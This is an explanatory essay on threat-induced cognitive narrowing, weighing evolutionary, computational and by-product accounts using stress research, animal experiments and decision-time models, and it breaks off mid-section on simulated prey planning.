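# Threat-Induced Cognitive Narrowing: Adaptive Tradeoff or Biological Artifact?

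## What threat does to thinking, and what is in dispute

Threat-induced cognitive narrowing is the tendency of people and other animals to attend to fewer things, hold less in mind and plan less far ahead when they face a threat (a signal that harm is likely). Psychologists have studied versions of it for more than a century. They broadly agree that some form of it occurs, though less uniformly than textbooks suggest, but disagree about why. Evolution may have shaped it as a defence. It may be what any mind with limited time and computing power ought to do in danger. Or it may be a side effect of the way brains are built, with no use of its own.

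Suppose a supervisor tells a payroll clerk that his next mistake will cost him a week's wages. The clerk has to check a long list of hours against contracts that differ on overtime, holidays and sick pay. His attention may narrow to the figures he expects the supervisor to inspect, so that he misses a note about a changed rate. His working memory, the small amount of information he can hold and use at once, may get worse, so that he loses the running total while looking up a rule. He may also plan less, starting at the top of the list even though sorting it by contract first would save him an hour.

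Working memory is one of the executive functions, the abilities that keep thought and action on a goal. The others are inhibiting responses and switching between tasks, and all of them depend largely on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer. Average losses under stress are modest in laboratory experiments. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants and found that stress lowered working memory by about 0.20 standard deviations. The loss was 0.30 when the task loaded memory heavily and close to zero when it did not. Severe stressors impaired it more than mild ones. Stress also made people worse at switching between rules and ignoring distracting information, but better, by about 0.30 standard deviations, at holding back a response they were primed to make. That improvement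 is hard to reconcile with the idea that stress simply makes people think worse.

Planning draws on these components, but a drop in one of them does not guarantee a drop in planning. Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016) tested planning and four other functions in 40 people in *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*. They described earlier findings on stress and executive functions as mixed in direction and size.

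### The stress response in outline

Acute stress is how the body and mind respond to a threat over minutes to about an hour. The response comes in two overlapping waves. According to *Learning and memory under stress*, the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and other organs automatically, triggers the release of catecholamines within seconds. These signalling chemicals, chiefly noradrenaline and dopamine, quickly change how several brain regions work, including the prefrontal cortex. Noradrenaline makes the brain respond more strongly to whatever stands out and reduces most other activity.

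The slower wave is cortisol, a hormone from the adrenal glands that helps free energy for the muscles and brain. *No changes in triple network engagement following (combined) noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation* reports that cortisol reaches the brain 15 to 30 minutes after noradrenaline, which returns to its normal level after roughly an hour.

Krugers and Joëls (2025), in *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner*, link these waves to two modes of behaviour. In the first 15 minutes, people and rodents are vigilant, concentrate on whatever seems important and fall back on simple strategies. More than an hour later, the slower effects of cortisol favour flexible choice and help the animal remember what happened and where. On this account, psychologists who test people only just after a scare miss the later, more flexible phase of the response.

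The human data do not fit the scheme neatly. Shields and colleagues expected the loss of working memory to fade or reverse with time after the stressor, but it grew. The size of a group's cortisol rise also did not predict the size of its loss, which suggests that cortisol alone does not explain the narrowing.

Chronic stress, which lasts for weeks or years, is a separate subject. Experimenters cannot ethically impose it on people, so almost all the controlled human evidence on narrowing comes from acute stress. The dispute over the function of narrowing therefore concerns stress that lasts minutes.

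### From forty mice to a law of performance

*The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908) is the best-known study in this field and the most misreported. Yerkes and Dodson trained forty dancing mice, a strain that tends to run in circles, to choose a white box over a black one. A mouse that started into the black box got an electric shock. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it chose correctly for three days running, and the experimenters counted the tests it needed before its errors stopped. They varied the strength of the shock and changed the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart.

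When the boxes differed greatly in brightness, mice generally learned faster with stronger shocks, up to 420 units on Yerkes and Dodson's scale, the strongest they used in that condition. At medium difficulty, a shock of about 300 units worked better than one of 125 or 500. When the boxes looked nearly alike, mice learned fastest at 195 units, not far above the weakest shock tried. The most effective shock was therefore weaker when the discrimination was harder.

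This result rests on tiny groups, with four mice at each shock strength in the easy and medium conditions and two in the hard one. Yerkes and Dodson attributed a bump in one of their curves to the small groups, and they admitted that with only three shock strengths at medium difficulty they might have missed the true optimum. They measured how fast the mice learned, but not arousal, attention or memory. Because the shock was both the threat and the only teaching signal, these data can't show which role slowed learning. The closest they came to describing narrowing was a remark that under strong shocks the mice chose as quickly as ever but were "less careful".

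*The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) traces how psychologists came to misstate Yerkes and Dodson's finding. They mostly ignored the original paper for decades. In the 1950s Donald Hebb, Elizabeth Duffy and Harold Schlosberg each asserted, without citing it, that performance rises and then falls as arousal increases, whatever the task. From the 1960s writers attached Yerkes and Dodson's names to Hebb's inverted U and left out the half of the finding that concerned easy tasks. *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?* (Sørensen and Barratt, 2014) repeats the error, giving the law as one inverted U relating arousal to performance.

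Managers also adopted the Yerkes-Dodson law. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, argues that the law has no empirical basis but is still used to support practices that keep workers under stress in the hope of better output. That verdict seems right about the single curve but too harsh on the original result. Half a century after Yerkes and Dodson, P. L. Broadhurst trained rats to escape from under water and found the same interaction between motivation and task difficulty. The rats learned an easy discrimination fastest under the strongest motivation, and a harder one fastest under an intermediate level. Neither experiment supports a rule about office work. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, describe the 1908 study as one of animal learning under compulsion, only tangentially related to human performance under stress.

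Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, offered an explanation of why difficulty matters that has held up better than the curve. Easterbrook proposed that strong emotion reduces the number of cues an animal uses, where a cue is any piece of information that guides what it does. On a simple task the lost cues are mostly irrelevant, so performance improves. A complex task needs many cues at once, so the same reduction removes some that matter. Under threat, the clerk would add a single column faster but reconcile three contracts worse. One mechanism thus accounts for both the gain and the loss, and it replaces the vague notion of difficulty with the number of cues a task needs, which an experimenter can at least try to count.

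Most memory researchers accept that emotion and narrowed attention go together. *Myths of trauma memory* (Davis, Hogan and Hart, 2024) reports considerable support for the link but also lists open questions. One is whether the emotion causes the narrowing, since a horrifying sight may produce both. Another is where attention goes. Witnesses to an armed robbery tend to look at the weapon and remember the robber's face poorly, which fits the theory that attention always narrows to whatever helps survival. That theory does not easily explain why some survivors of assault recall the wallpaper.

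Researchers also disagree over whether threat itself narrows attention or arousal alone is enough. Easterbrook wrote of drive, not arousal. In 2011, Henk van Steenbergen and colleagues showed people pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Both kinds widened the pupils, a sign of arousal, but only the unpleasant ones made attention more selective. Sørensen and Barratt replied that they could sharpen selection by raising alertness without emotional content, and that the same manipulation tended to reduce how much people could hold in visual short-term memory. They propose that arousal narrows attention generally and that a threatening object gets an extra share of the attention that remains. If they are right, part of the narrowing does not depend on threat.

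### Goals and habits

Threat may also change how an agent chooses actions. An agent using goal-directed control chooses an action by working out its consequences. Control is habitual when the agent repeats an action that a situation has come to trigger, whatever the consequences now are. A clerk who still approves overtime at the old rate a month after it changed, because he has always used that rate, is acting from habit. Habits require less computation but adapt poorly to change, so a shift towards them would be one way of planning less.

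Psychologists distinguish goal-directed action from habit by making an outcome less attractive and seeing whether people stop working for it. In experiments that Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf published in 2009 and 2010, participants learned which symbols tended to bring chocolate milk and which orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, and chose between the symbols again with neither drink on offer. Someone pursuing a goal would avoid the symbol associated with the food they were sick of, but participants under stress kept choosing it.

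Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments with larger groups, analysing 80 people in one and 95 in the other. Those in the stress group held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while an experimenter watched and criticised. Afterwards they favoured neither food's symbol over the other, but the unstressed participants behaved the same way. Because the unstressed group showed no goal-directed behaviour, the experiments could not show whether stress reduces it, so the replication neither confirms nor refutes the shift. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe a general risk in such experiments, which is that a person who still wants the drink because the meal did not spoil their appetite will appear to be acting from habit.

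Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used a different test. They trained 129 people to press a particular key for each of eight pictures, 98 times per picture, and then set tasks in which the trained key was sometimes wrong. The training interfered no more in people under stress than in the others, and the sample was large enough that a medium-sized effect would very probably have shown up. Earlier studies that did find an effect often found it only in some people, such as those with low working memory or a strong cortisol response.

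Krugers and Joëls still count a shift to simple strategies as part of the early stress response. They cite experiments in which rodents and people under stress stopped navigating by the layout of the room and solved the task by using a single nearby cue instead. These experiments are decent evidence that stress changes navigation strategy. The evidence for a general shift toward habit under stress is weaker than the evidence for a loss of working memory.

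### What "adaptive" can mean

Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed that biologists reserve the word *adaptation* for features that natural selection built for their current role. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is an example. They used *exaptation* for features that help now but that selection did not build for their current role. A by-product is a trait that selection did not favour for itself but that accompanies one it did favour. NCSE's *Misconception Monday*, a column from an American science-education group, gives the example of blood's redness, which results from haemoglobin's chemistry and has no function. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) holds that all forms of life are made up of adaptations, their by-products and random noise.

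In a tradeoff, a gain in one ability requires a loss in another. Male guppies, for example, have bright patches that attract both females and the fish that eat guppies. A constraint is a limit on what evolution or an engineer can do, set by time, energy, materials or inherited design. *Biological constraint, evolutionary spandrels and antagonistic pleiotropy* gives the example that no cell can maximise both the rate and the yield of its production of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. Constraints like this often make a tradeoff unavoidable.

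Mismatch is harm done by a once useful response in conditions unlike those in which it evolved. Turtle hatchlings crawl towards the brightest horizon, which for most of their history was the sea but on some beaches is now a row of street lamps. Krugers and Joëls apply a related idea to single lifetimes, arguing that many stress responses that look faulty in a laboratory suit an animal well as long as its surroundings resemble those its past experience predicted.

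### Four questions in one

To ask whether cognitive narrowing is an adaptive tradeoff or a biological artifact is to ask at least four things:

1. Did natural selection favour narrowing, or did narrowing come along with something else?
2. Given the limits of the brain, is narrowing the best response to danger?
3. Does it help with the tasks people face under threat today?
4. Would a mind built differently show it?

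The answers can come apart. Selection may have favoured narrowing because it saved animals from predators, and it may still ruin the payroll.

Even if narrowing was selected for, that does not settle what a differently built mind would do under threat. A man who drops his shopping to catch a falling child does the right thing, but he has to drop it because he has only two hands. With four, he could have kept it. His response is both the best available to him and the result of a limit. The most common theory of stress and executive function, as Shields and colleagues summarise it, has the same form. It holds that stress moves finite mental resources away from working memory and towards the threat. The move may be useful, but it is needed only because the resources are finite. Showing that narrowing is a mere by-product would not settle the question either, because it may be a by-product of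 something that every mind needs.

In 1967, Herbert Simon argued that the nervous system handles one thing at a time, serves many needs and faces unpredictable threats and opportunities. Any system in that position needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when something urgent comes up, and he assigned that job to emotion. The reasoning applies to an engineered mind, one whose architecture or training designers choose, if it also handles one thing at a time and serves many goals. It follows that the clerk must be able to drop the payroll if the building catches fire, but not that he must add up worse for as long as the supervisor stands behind him. An agent with spare processing capacity could give some of it to the threat and carry on with the sums.

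Coercion means getting work from an agent by threatening to harm it if it does not comply. If any mind that must act with limited resources narrows under threat, coercion will continue to spoil careful work, whoever or whatever does it. If narrowing instead comes from how brains are built, a designer could make a mind that works as well under threat as without it. That would remove one practical reason not to coerce, though forced labour has other sources of inefficiency.

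## The evolutionary case that narrowing protects the animal

Many stress researchers regard narrowing as part of a defence. Schwabe and Daskalakis (2025), in *Stress and Cognition*, write that the changes stress causes in the brain and thinking are "not merely byproducts or detrimental" but part of an adaptive response. Krugers and Joëls hold that the simple strategies people and rodents use just after a stressor "optimally promote short-term survival". The reasoning is that an animal with a predator close behind it gains nothing from abilities that help only later, and may die if they slow it down. Selection should then have favoured brains that suspend those abilities in danger and restore them afterwards.

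### Defence at different distances

Much of the evidence concerns what animals do as a predator gets closer. In 1988 the psychologists Michael Fanselow and L. S. Lester proposed that an animal's defence depends on how near the animal is to capture in distance, time and probability. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* (Smith, Markowitz and colleagues, including Fanselow, 2022) sets out the resulting threat-imminence sequence.

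Narrowing begins before the animal has detected a threat. A rat that leaves its nest for ground where predators may hunt becomes more watchful and changes how it eats. Experimenters showed this by housing rats for long periods in an enclosure with a safe nest and a feeding area, where they pressed a lever for food and occasionally got a shock at random. When shocks were rare, the rats ate fewer but larger meals, which kept their weight up while reducing their time in the feeding area. When shocks became more likely, at about the rate that makes rats freeze, they ate less and lost weight.

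When a rat detects a predator nearby, its main response is to freeze, usually in a corner or beside an object. Movement attracts a predator's attention and can trigger an attack, so keeping still helps whether or not the predator has seen the rat. If the predator attacks anyway, the rat jumps, screams and struggles. Smith and colleagues write that behaviour under threat "becomes limited" to a small set of defences that protected the species in the past.

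Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, present a formula by the ecologists Lima and Dill that helps to explain this order. An animal's chance of dying on a trip is

P(killed) = 1 − exp(−αdT)

where α is how often it meets a predator, d is the probability that a meeting kills it, and T is the time it spends exposed. Take a rat that meets a predator once in ten hours (α = 0.1), dies in one meeting out of five (d = 0.2) and stays out for five hours. Its risk is 9.5 per cent, and halving its time outside reduces this to 4.9 per cent. Before any meeting, the rat can lower α and T by choosing where, when and how long to feed, and doing this well takes memory and foresight. Once a predator is in front of it, what it can still lower is d, and it has very little time.

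On this account, deliberation gives way to reflex as a threat gets closer because the animal has less time to choose. A distant threat leaves time to compare escape routes and predict the predator's moves. During an attack, even the best route is useless if the animal finds it too late. Mobbs and colleagues therefore expect fast, largely inborn midbrain circuits to take over, above all the periaqueductal grey, which produces freezing, flight and fighting. Models of how long a mind should think before acting express similar reasoning mathematically.

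The sequence describes what animals do, though, and only indirectly what they attend to or hold in mind. It also doesn't imply that threat in general makes animals plan less. Rats that switch to larger, less frequent meals are adjusting to danger in advance. Smith and colleagues report similar behavior in shoppers during the COVID-19 pandemic, when those who felt more threatened bought more on fewer trips. So the account predicts narrowing when a threat is close, and something nearer the opposite when it is far away.

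### A chase in a brain scanner

In 2007 Mobbs and colleagues looked for this sequence in the human brain. Fourteen volunteers lay in a scanner and steered a blue triangle through a maze while a computer-controlled circle chased it. Before each chase they learned whether capture would bring one electric shock or three. Chases lasted between 16 and 32 seconds, and the volunteers did not know how long each would be, so they could not just hold out until the end. In a comparison task with no risk of shock, they copied the movements from an earlier chase.

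While the circle was far away, activity rose in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of that region. As the circle closed in, activity shifted to the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, most strongly when three shocks were at stake. People who dreaded capture more also showed more activity there. In a follow-up experiment, midbrain activity correlated with wrong button presses that ran the player into a wall. According to *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, these errors became more common when harm was imminent.

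This result matches the rat findings, but it is weaker evidence about narrowing than it looks. The study had only fourteen participants. The region that lost activity is not the part of the prefrontal cortex that researchers usually connect with working memory, and Mobbs and colleagues note that it becomes more active when people see a safety signal or when a threat retreats. Its activity when the threat is distant may therefore reflect relief rather than planning. In a later imaging experiment, *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals in the human brain*, an approaching threat again increased activity in the brainstem, but no region became more active as the threat moved away. The volunteers in the 2007 study also evaded the circle for longer when the threat was three shocks rather than one (about 24 seconds versus 19), so greater danger seems to have made them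 play better, at least until the last moments.

Even with an attacker seconds away, people do not act purely on reflex. In *Functional sophistication in human escape* (Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues, 2023), 59 people picked fruit in virtual reality, walking freely around a real room, while animals such as bears and elephants charged them. Some attacks left only 1.5 seconds to escape. In one test, an invisible shield protected participants during half of the attacks by a panther, which made running to the shelter pointless. The first time this happened, 3 per cent ran for the shelter, compared with 80 per cent of those without a shield. In another test, participants learned that they could stop certain panthers by raising both hands. They did so from the first attack onwards, and nobody ran.

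Their control was goal-directed even with almost no time to think. But inside the shield, they picked fruit more slowly when a panther appeared (0.8 pieces a second instead of 1.1) and looked around more. The threat took attention away from their task even though it could not hurt them, which is evidence for one kind of narrowing. However, their decision about whether to run stayed flexible, which is evidence against the kind that would make decisions rigid. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* suggests that quick escapes can be clever because the animal may have done the calculation earlier and stored the answer, such as the way to its burrow. Sporrer and colleagues acknowledge that people might use a simpler process when they have less than 1.5 seconds left. The panther was also virtual, so the experiment could not test what people do when they really expect to die.

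### Two networks and a late recovery

The threat-imminence sequence plays out in seconds, but a related account covers the minutes and hours after a scare and deals directly with executive functions. *Stress-Related Noradrenergic Activity Prompts Large-Scale Neural Network Reconfiguration* (Hermans, van Marle and colleagues, 2011) starts from the claim that stress puts the brain in a state that "fosters rapid defense mechanisms". Hermans later developed this into a model of two brain networks, and Bownds (2014) reprints its published summary in *Response of large scale brain networks to acute stress*. The salience network, which includes the amygdala and the anterior insula, responds to whatever matters most at the moment. The executive control network, which includes the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex and areas further back, supports working memory and deliberate control.

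According to the model, stress shifts resources from the executive network to the salience network. The person becomes more fearful and vigilant but has less control over thought. Once the stress subsides, the balance reverses, which calms emotional reactions and "enhances higher-order cognitive processes important for long-term survival".

This kind of vigilance widens attention in some ways. Mobbs and colleagues explain that a steady release of noradrenaline makes an animal scan its surroundings more widely while attending less to the task in hand. A frightened clerk might miss a changed overtime rate but notice footsteps in the corridor. The noradrenaline also removes the attentional blink, people's usual failure to notice the second of two things that appear in quick succession.

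The later recovery matters to the evolutionary argument because it looks organised. If stress merely disabled the prefrontal cortex, one would expect function to return gradually as the chemicals cleared. Krugers and Joëls instead describe an active process in which cortisol, or its rodent equivalent, acts on the brain through two kinds of receptor. One kind works within minutes and supports the emergency response. The other works more slowly, by changing gene activity, and it dampens emotion and brings on the later, more flexible phase. Krugers and Joëls compare the two actions to an on/off switch. The hormone that helps produce the emergency state thus also helps end it, at about the time when an animal that has survived could use more flexible thinking to learn from what happened.

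That timing is good evidence that selection shaped the recovery, but much weaker evidence that it shaped the narrowing. Even if losing working memory were an unavoidable effect of an emergency, selection would still favour restoring it quickly. Similarly, the body closely regulates a sprinter's hard breathing after a race because it needs the oxygen, but running short of breath did not help him to win. The human timing is also less tidy than the model suggests, because the loss of working memory grew in the experiments that Shields and colleagues pooled.

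Recent tests support half of the model. Researchers in the Netherlands recruited 83 students and scanned the brains of 70 of them on two days, one stressful and one calm. On the stressful day, the students held a foot in ice water for three minutes, then counted backwards in steps of 17 while a stranger stared at them and made them start again after every mistake. In scans soon afterwards, the salience network responded more strongly than on the calm day, and the students reacted faster to unexpected faces. In scans that began more than an hour and a half after the stressor, the network's response had returned to normal, as the model predicts.

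The executive control network, however, did not change in either phase, and the students did no worse on a working memory test in which they had to spot a number that matched the one two places back. The researchers suggest that their stressor was too mild. That may be right, as severe stressors impair working memory more than mild ones. But if the salience network can gain while the executive network loses nothing, then vigilance does not always reduce control, which is awkward for the model.

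Two other results are harder to fit to the model. Watanabe and colleagues scanned about 100 people before and for up to 90 minutes after they put a hand in ice water. As Matthiesen summarises the work, brain activity changed most about an hour after the stressor, when two networks moved in opposite directions depending on how stressed the person was. This fits the idea of a distinct late phase, although the finding is more about differences between people than an average shift from one network to the other. The study of noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation that helped to date the two hormonal waves found no change in network engagement, as its title states. If that null result holds, the chemicals that the model relies on are not enough to shift the balance without an actual threat.

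### Why false alarms are worth having

Most of the threats that set off a stress response turn out to be harmless. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains this with what he calls the smoke detector principle. People put up with an alarm that goes off whenever they burn toast because missing a real fire would be far worse.

Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle that could be a fox. Running costs it C, whether or not the fox exists. Staying put costs it D if there is a fox and nothing if there isn't. If running always saves the rabbit, it should run whenever the probability p of a fox satisfies

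p × D > C, or p > C/D.

If the rabbit gives up one meal each time it dashes for its burrow, and would lose 2,000 future meals by dying, it should run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1 in 2,000. For rustles right at that threshold, it will run from nothing 1,999 times for every time it runs from a fox, and the one avoided death makes up for all the missed meals. If running improves its chance of surviving a fox by only 40 percentage points, the benefit of running from a real fox falls to 800 meals and the threshold rises to 1 in 800. That still leaves 799 false alarms for each fox, so a rabbit that runs exactly when it should would look far too nervous.

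The principle also helps explain responses to threats other than predators. Smith and colleagues suggest that a defence that evolved against predators later came to respond to other dangers, which would explain why rats react to a signal for electric shock much as they do to a cat. A supervisor's threat to dock a week's wages could easily trigger a defence that uses few resources and has a low threshold.

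But the calculation doesn't cover attention, memory or planning. It shows why the response should start too often, and it would apply equally to a rabbit that ran 2,000 times without any narrowing. If narrowing makes each false alarm more harmful, that harm is part of C, and selection should have removed narrowing unless it also made escape more likely. The principle does affect how to interpret the experiments. If narrowing comes with every alarm but helps only when the fox is real, most episodes will be useless even if narrowing is an adaptation. Poor results on a memory test after a harmless scare are therefore weak evidence about whether narrowing evolved as a defence.

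### Bumblebees and hidden spiders

If narrowing depended on the particular chemistry of the prefrontal cortex, animals without one should not show it. Bumblebees have no prefrontal cortex, and their lineage split from that of mammals more than 500 million years ago. Wang, Chittka and Ings (2018), in *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics*, trained bees in an artificial meadow of sixteen flowers. Eight were dark yellow and held strong sugar solution, and the other eight were slightly lighter and held weak solution. After 200 visits, the experimenters put model crab spiders on two of the dark flowers. A bee that landed on either one got nothing to drink, and two sponge-covered robotic arms held it for two seconds.

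The bees' accuracy in choosing good flowers fell by 23.6 per cent when the spiders were the same colour as the flowers, and so hard to see, but by only 6 per cent when the spiders were white and easy to see. With the hidden spiders, the bees decided about as quickly as before. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the scoring, because once spiders occupied two of the good flowers, only six of the sixteen flowers counted as correct. But the same scoring applied to both groups of bees, so it does not easily explain why accuracy fell so much more with hidden spiders.

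Wang and colleagues think that the bees looked for spiders first and had less time left to compare colours, like the clerk who misreads a contract while watching the supervisor. But looking for spiders was a second task, and any animal may do a task worse when it has to fit another into the same time. To show that threat itself changes how bees think, an experimenter would have to frighten them without giving them anything to search for. The experiment suggests that a loss of accuracy under threat doesn't require a prefrontal cortex, which fits a general limit on processing at least as well as it fits an evolved defence.

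The bees' response also did not maximise the nectar they collected. Without spiders, faster bees gathered more. With spiders, accuracy explained about twice as much of the difference in nectar collected between bees as speed did, yet many bees became less accurate. Wang and colleagues found no sign that individual bees switched to the best tactic, and they suspect that limits on perception and cognition prevented it. Giving up some nectar to stay alive could still make sense for a bee, but the bees were already so good at avoiding spiders that the experimenters could not measure whether any tactic made them safer.

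A third group of bees found bitter quinine in the lighter flowers instead of weak sugar. Their accuracy did not fall significantly under threat, even though the spiders they faced were also hard to see. The group had only ten bees, which differed little from one another, so this is only tentative evidence. If the result holds, bees can watch for predators and still tell flowers apart when mistakes are unpleasant enough.

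### What the account forbids

Anyone can invent a use for a trait after seeing it. If stressed people had turned out to remember more and plan further ahead, someone would have explained how that helped their ancestors survive. The evolutionary account is credible only to the extent that it rules out some possible findings.

The evolutionary account rules out several results. Narrowing should be weaker when a threat is days away than when it is seconds away, because a distant threat leaves time to think. Attention should range widely until the animal finds the threat, and only then settle on it. *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* places selective attention at that point in the sequence. Threat should not generally make an animal worse at dealing with the threat itself. If an experimenter could prevent only the narrowing, the animal should escape less often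 on average. An animal that kept its full working memory and still escaped just as well would count heavily against the account.

Krugers and Joëls, who also defend the adaptive view, report that in rodents noradrenaline makes memories of a frightening place more precise, while corticosterone-like hormones given after training make the animals fear similar places too. They regard precise memory as useful in predictable surroundings and general fear as useful in unpredictable ones. Both claims are reasonable, but together they allow either result to count as adaptive. To test them, an experimenter would have to predict which surroundings an animal's past has prepared it for, and then show that it does better there than an animal with a different past. Krugers and Joëls recommend taking an animal's history into account, which would make such predictions possible.

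The same standard applies to the payroll clerk. His wages are at risk, but nothing will happen in the next few seconds, and careful planning is the best way to keep them. According to the threat-imminence sequence, he should therefore think further ahead than usual. If he thinks less far ahead, a defender of the evolutionary case has to claim that his brain treats the supervisor as a predator at close range, and has to support that claim with evidence other than the clerk's mistakes.

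## The computational case that any limited mind should think less in danger

The evolutionary argument starts from the predators our ancestors faced, but a more general argument needs only the assumption that thinking takes time. If harm can arrive while an agent is still deciding, each further moment of thought adds risk, and eventually that risk outweighs any benefit of thinking longer. This applies equally to a rat, a person and a program. If this argument is right, some narrowing under threat is a good use of a limited mind, whatever its evolutionary history.

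### When to stop thinking

The central idea is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) traces to work by Russell and Wefald in 1991. This value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the loss from the time and effort spent thinking. An agent should keep thinking while some computation has positive value, and act when none does. Suppose an official must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Another run of the weather model can be worth the wait if it might improve the list of cities. Even an accurate run has no value if no result would change the list.

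Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out how long to think when each extra second improves the decision by less than the one before. One of their examples is a doctor whose patient loses something with every moment of delay. Leaving aside a tiny fixed cost for working out when to stop, the net value of thinking for t seconds is

1 − e^(−kt) − ct

where k is how quickly thinking improves the decision and c is the cost of each second's delay. The best time to stop is ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds. Doubling the cost of delay reduces it to 2.23 seconds, and the net value of the whole exercise falls from 0.23 to 0.02. If c rises to 0.1, the doctor should act at once.

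Urgency shortens thinking in this formula, but higher stakes lengthen it. If a good decision becomes twice as valuable while the penalty for delay stays at 0.04, the best stopping time rises from 9.16 seconds to 16.1. A threat can raise the urgency, the stakes, or both. The payroll clerk faces higher stakes but no deadline, so this formula also implies that he should think longer. Many threats do not make delay harmful, so the computational case for narrowing does not cover them.

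### A worked example

Take an animal that has noticed signs of a predator and has to choose an escape route. If it follows its first impulse, it survives with probability 0.70. Thinking raises this towards 0.95, quickly at first and then more slowly, but the predator may attack in the meantime. Its chance of surviving if it thinks for t seconds is

S(t) = (0.95 − 0.25e^(−t/T)) × e^(−ht)

Here h is the attack rate, meaning the rate per second at which a fatal attack arrives while the animal is still thinking. T is the time thinking takes to pay off: after T seconds, the animal has made about 63 per cent of the possible improvement. The first factor grows with thought and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best thinking time,

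t* = T × ln[(1 + hT) / (3.8hT)]

or zero if that expression is negative. The figures are invented, but they show how the quantities interact.

| Attack rate h (per second) | Time to pay off T | Best thinking time | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 s | 3.3 s | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1 s | 1.1 s | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 s | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 s | 0.17 s | 0.83 |

For the slower thinker, the best thinking time falls from 3.3 seconds to zero as the attack rate rises. At the highest rate, thinking for one second would reduce its chance of survival from 0.70 to 0.52. A mind ten times as fast, in the same danger, should think for 0.17 seconds, which raises its chance of survival by 13 percentage points.

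If the animal stops thinking at the best moment, its survival depends only on the product hT, where h is the attack rate and T is smaller for a faster mind. A mind ten times as fast therefore offsets ten times the danger. Thinking helps only if hT is below about 0.36, so a fast enough mind can benefit from thinking at any attack rate. A faster mind should still think less as danger grows (0.17 seconds instead of 0.33 when h rises from 0.1 to 0.5, with T at 0.1), but it loses less by doing so than a slower mind would.

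The limit of 0.36 also depends on how good the first impulse is. It equals the most that thinking could add to the animal's chance of survival, 0.25, divided by the chance it already has if it acts on impulse, 0.70. If the first impulse saved the animal only 35 per cent of the time, and thinking could still raise that to 95 per cent, the limit would be about 1.7. Stopping to think is therefore worthwhile at much higher levels of danger for an animal with poor reflexes than for one with good reflexes.

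In *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013) applied the same exponential fall in survival to an animal that must decide whether a stranger is predator or prey. The animal gathers evidence until it is sure enough to approach or withdraw. The best policy is to withdraw immediately if a predator is likely enough at the outset, and to approach immediately if one is very unlikely. Deliberating is most useful when the animal is unsure, and it is worthwhile in more cases when predators are slower. So danger can shorten deliberation either because a predator is already likely enough to justify withdrawing or because delay lowers the chance of survival.

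Delay is sometimes safer. *A Corticothalamic Circuit Trades off Speed for Safety during Decision-Making* describes mice that had to choose whether to approach food in the presence of danger. The mice gave up speed for safety and adjusted their caution to how near the danger was. A mouse that has not yet gone near the danger can often wait, because it would get hurt by acting too soon. In the worked example, h would then be close to zero, and the animal should take its time.

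### Stopping early and thinking worse

The formula justifies thinking for less time, but a loss of working memory looks more like thinking worse during that time, which the formula doesn't justify. A mind that can hold less at once usually needs longer to compare the same options, so T is larger. If the attack rate is 0.1 and stress doubles T from one second to two, the animal's chance of survival falls from 0.78 to 0.72, even if it stops thinking at the best possible moment.

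The loss could still be worthwhile if the missing capacity went into something that reduced the danger, such as watching for the predator. Because survival depends on hT, a diversion that doubles T improves survival only if it also more than halves h. If the extra watchfulness cut the attack rate to a third, survival would rise to 0.81. If stress moves finite resources from working memory to the threat, as the theory holds, the move is efficient only when it cuts the danger by a larger factor than it slows thinking. Anyone who defends the loss of working memory as optimal therefore has to show what the diverted capacity achieves.

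There is a computational case for attending to fewer things even when there is no threat. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked 161 people to steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then to rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers assumed that an efficient planner chooses a simplified picture of the maze by weighing how well a plan based on it works in the real maze against a penalty for each obstacle included. People were more aware of the obstacles that such a planner would include. In another experiment, relevance to the plan also predicted which obstacles people could recall, although some of the relevant ones lay far from the best route.

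If processing each extra detail has a greater downside under threat, an efficient mind should leave out more details, starting with the least useful. Easterbrook's idea that emotion removes irrelevant cues before relevant ones has this form, and it gives a way to tell efficient narrowing from damage. A clerk who stops noticing the calendar on the wall is saving effort sensibly. If he misses the note about the changed rate but still notices the calendar, the need to save computation doesn't justify his narrowing.

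### Planning in sight of a predator

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated prey crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. Prey that acted from habit chose among routes that had worked before, favouring the most successful, and followed the chosen route to the end whatever the predator did. Prey that could plan simulated up to 5,000 future states, based on its own moves and the predator's replies, and planned again after every move. The researchers varied how far the animals could see and how much of the grid was covered by obstacles.

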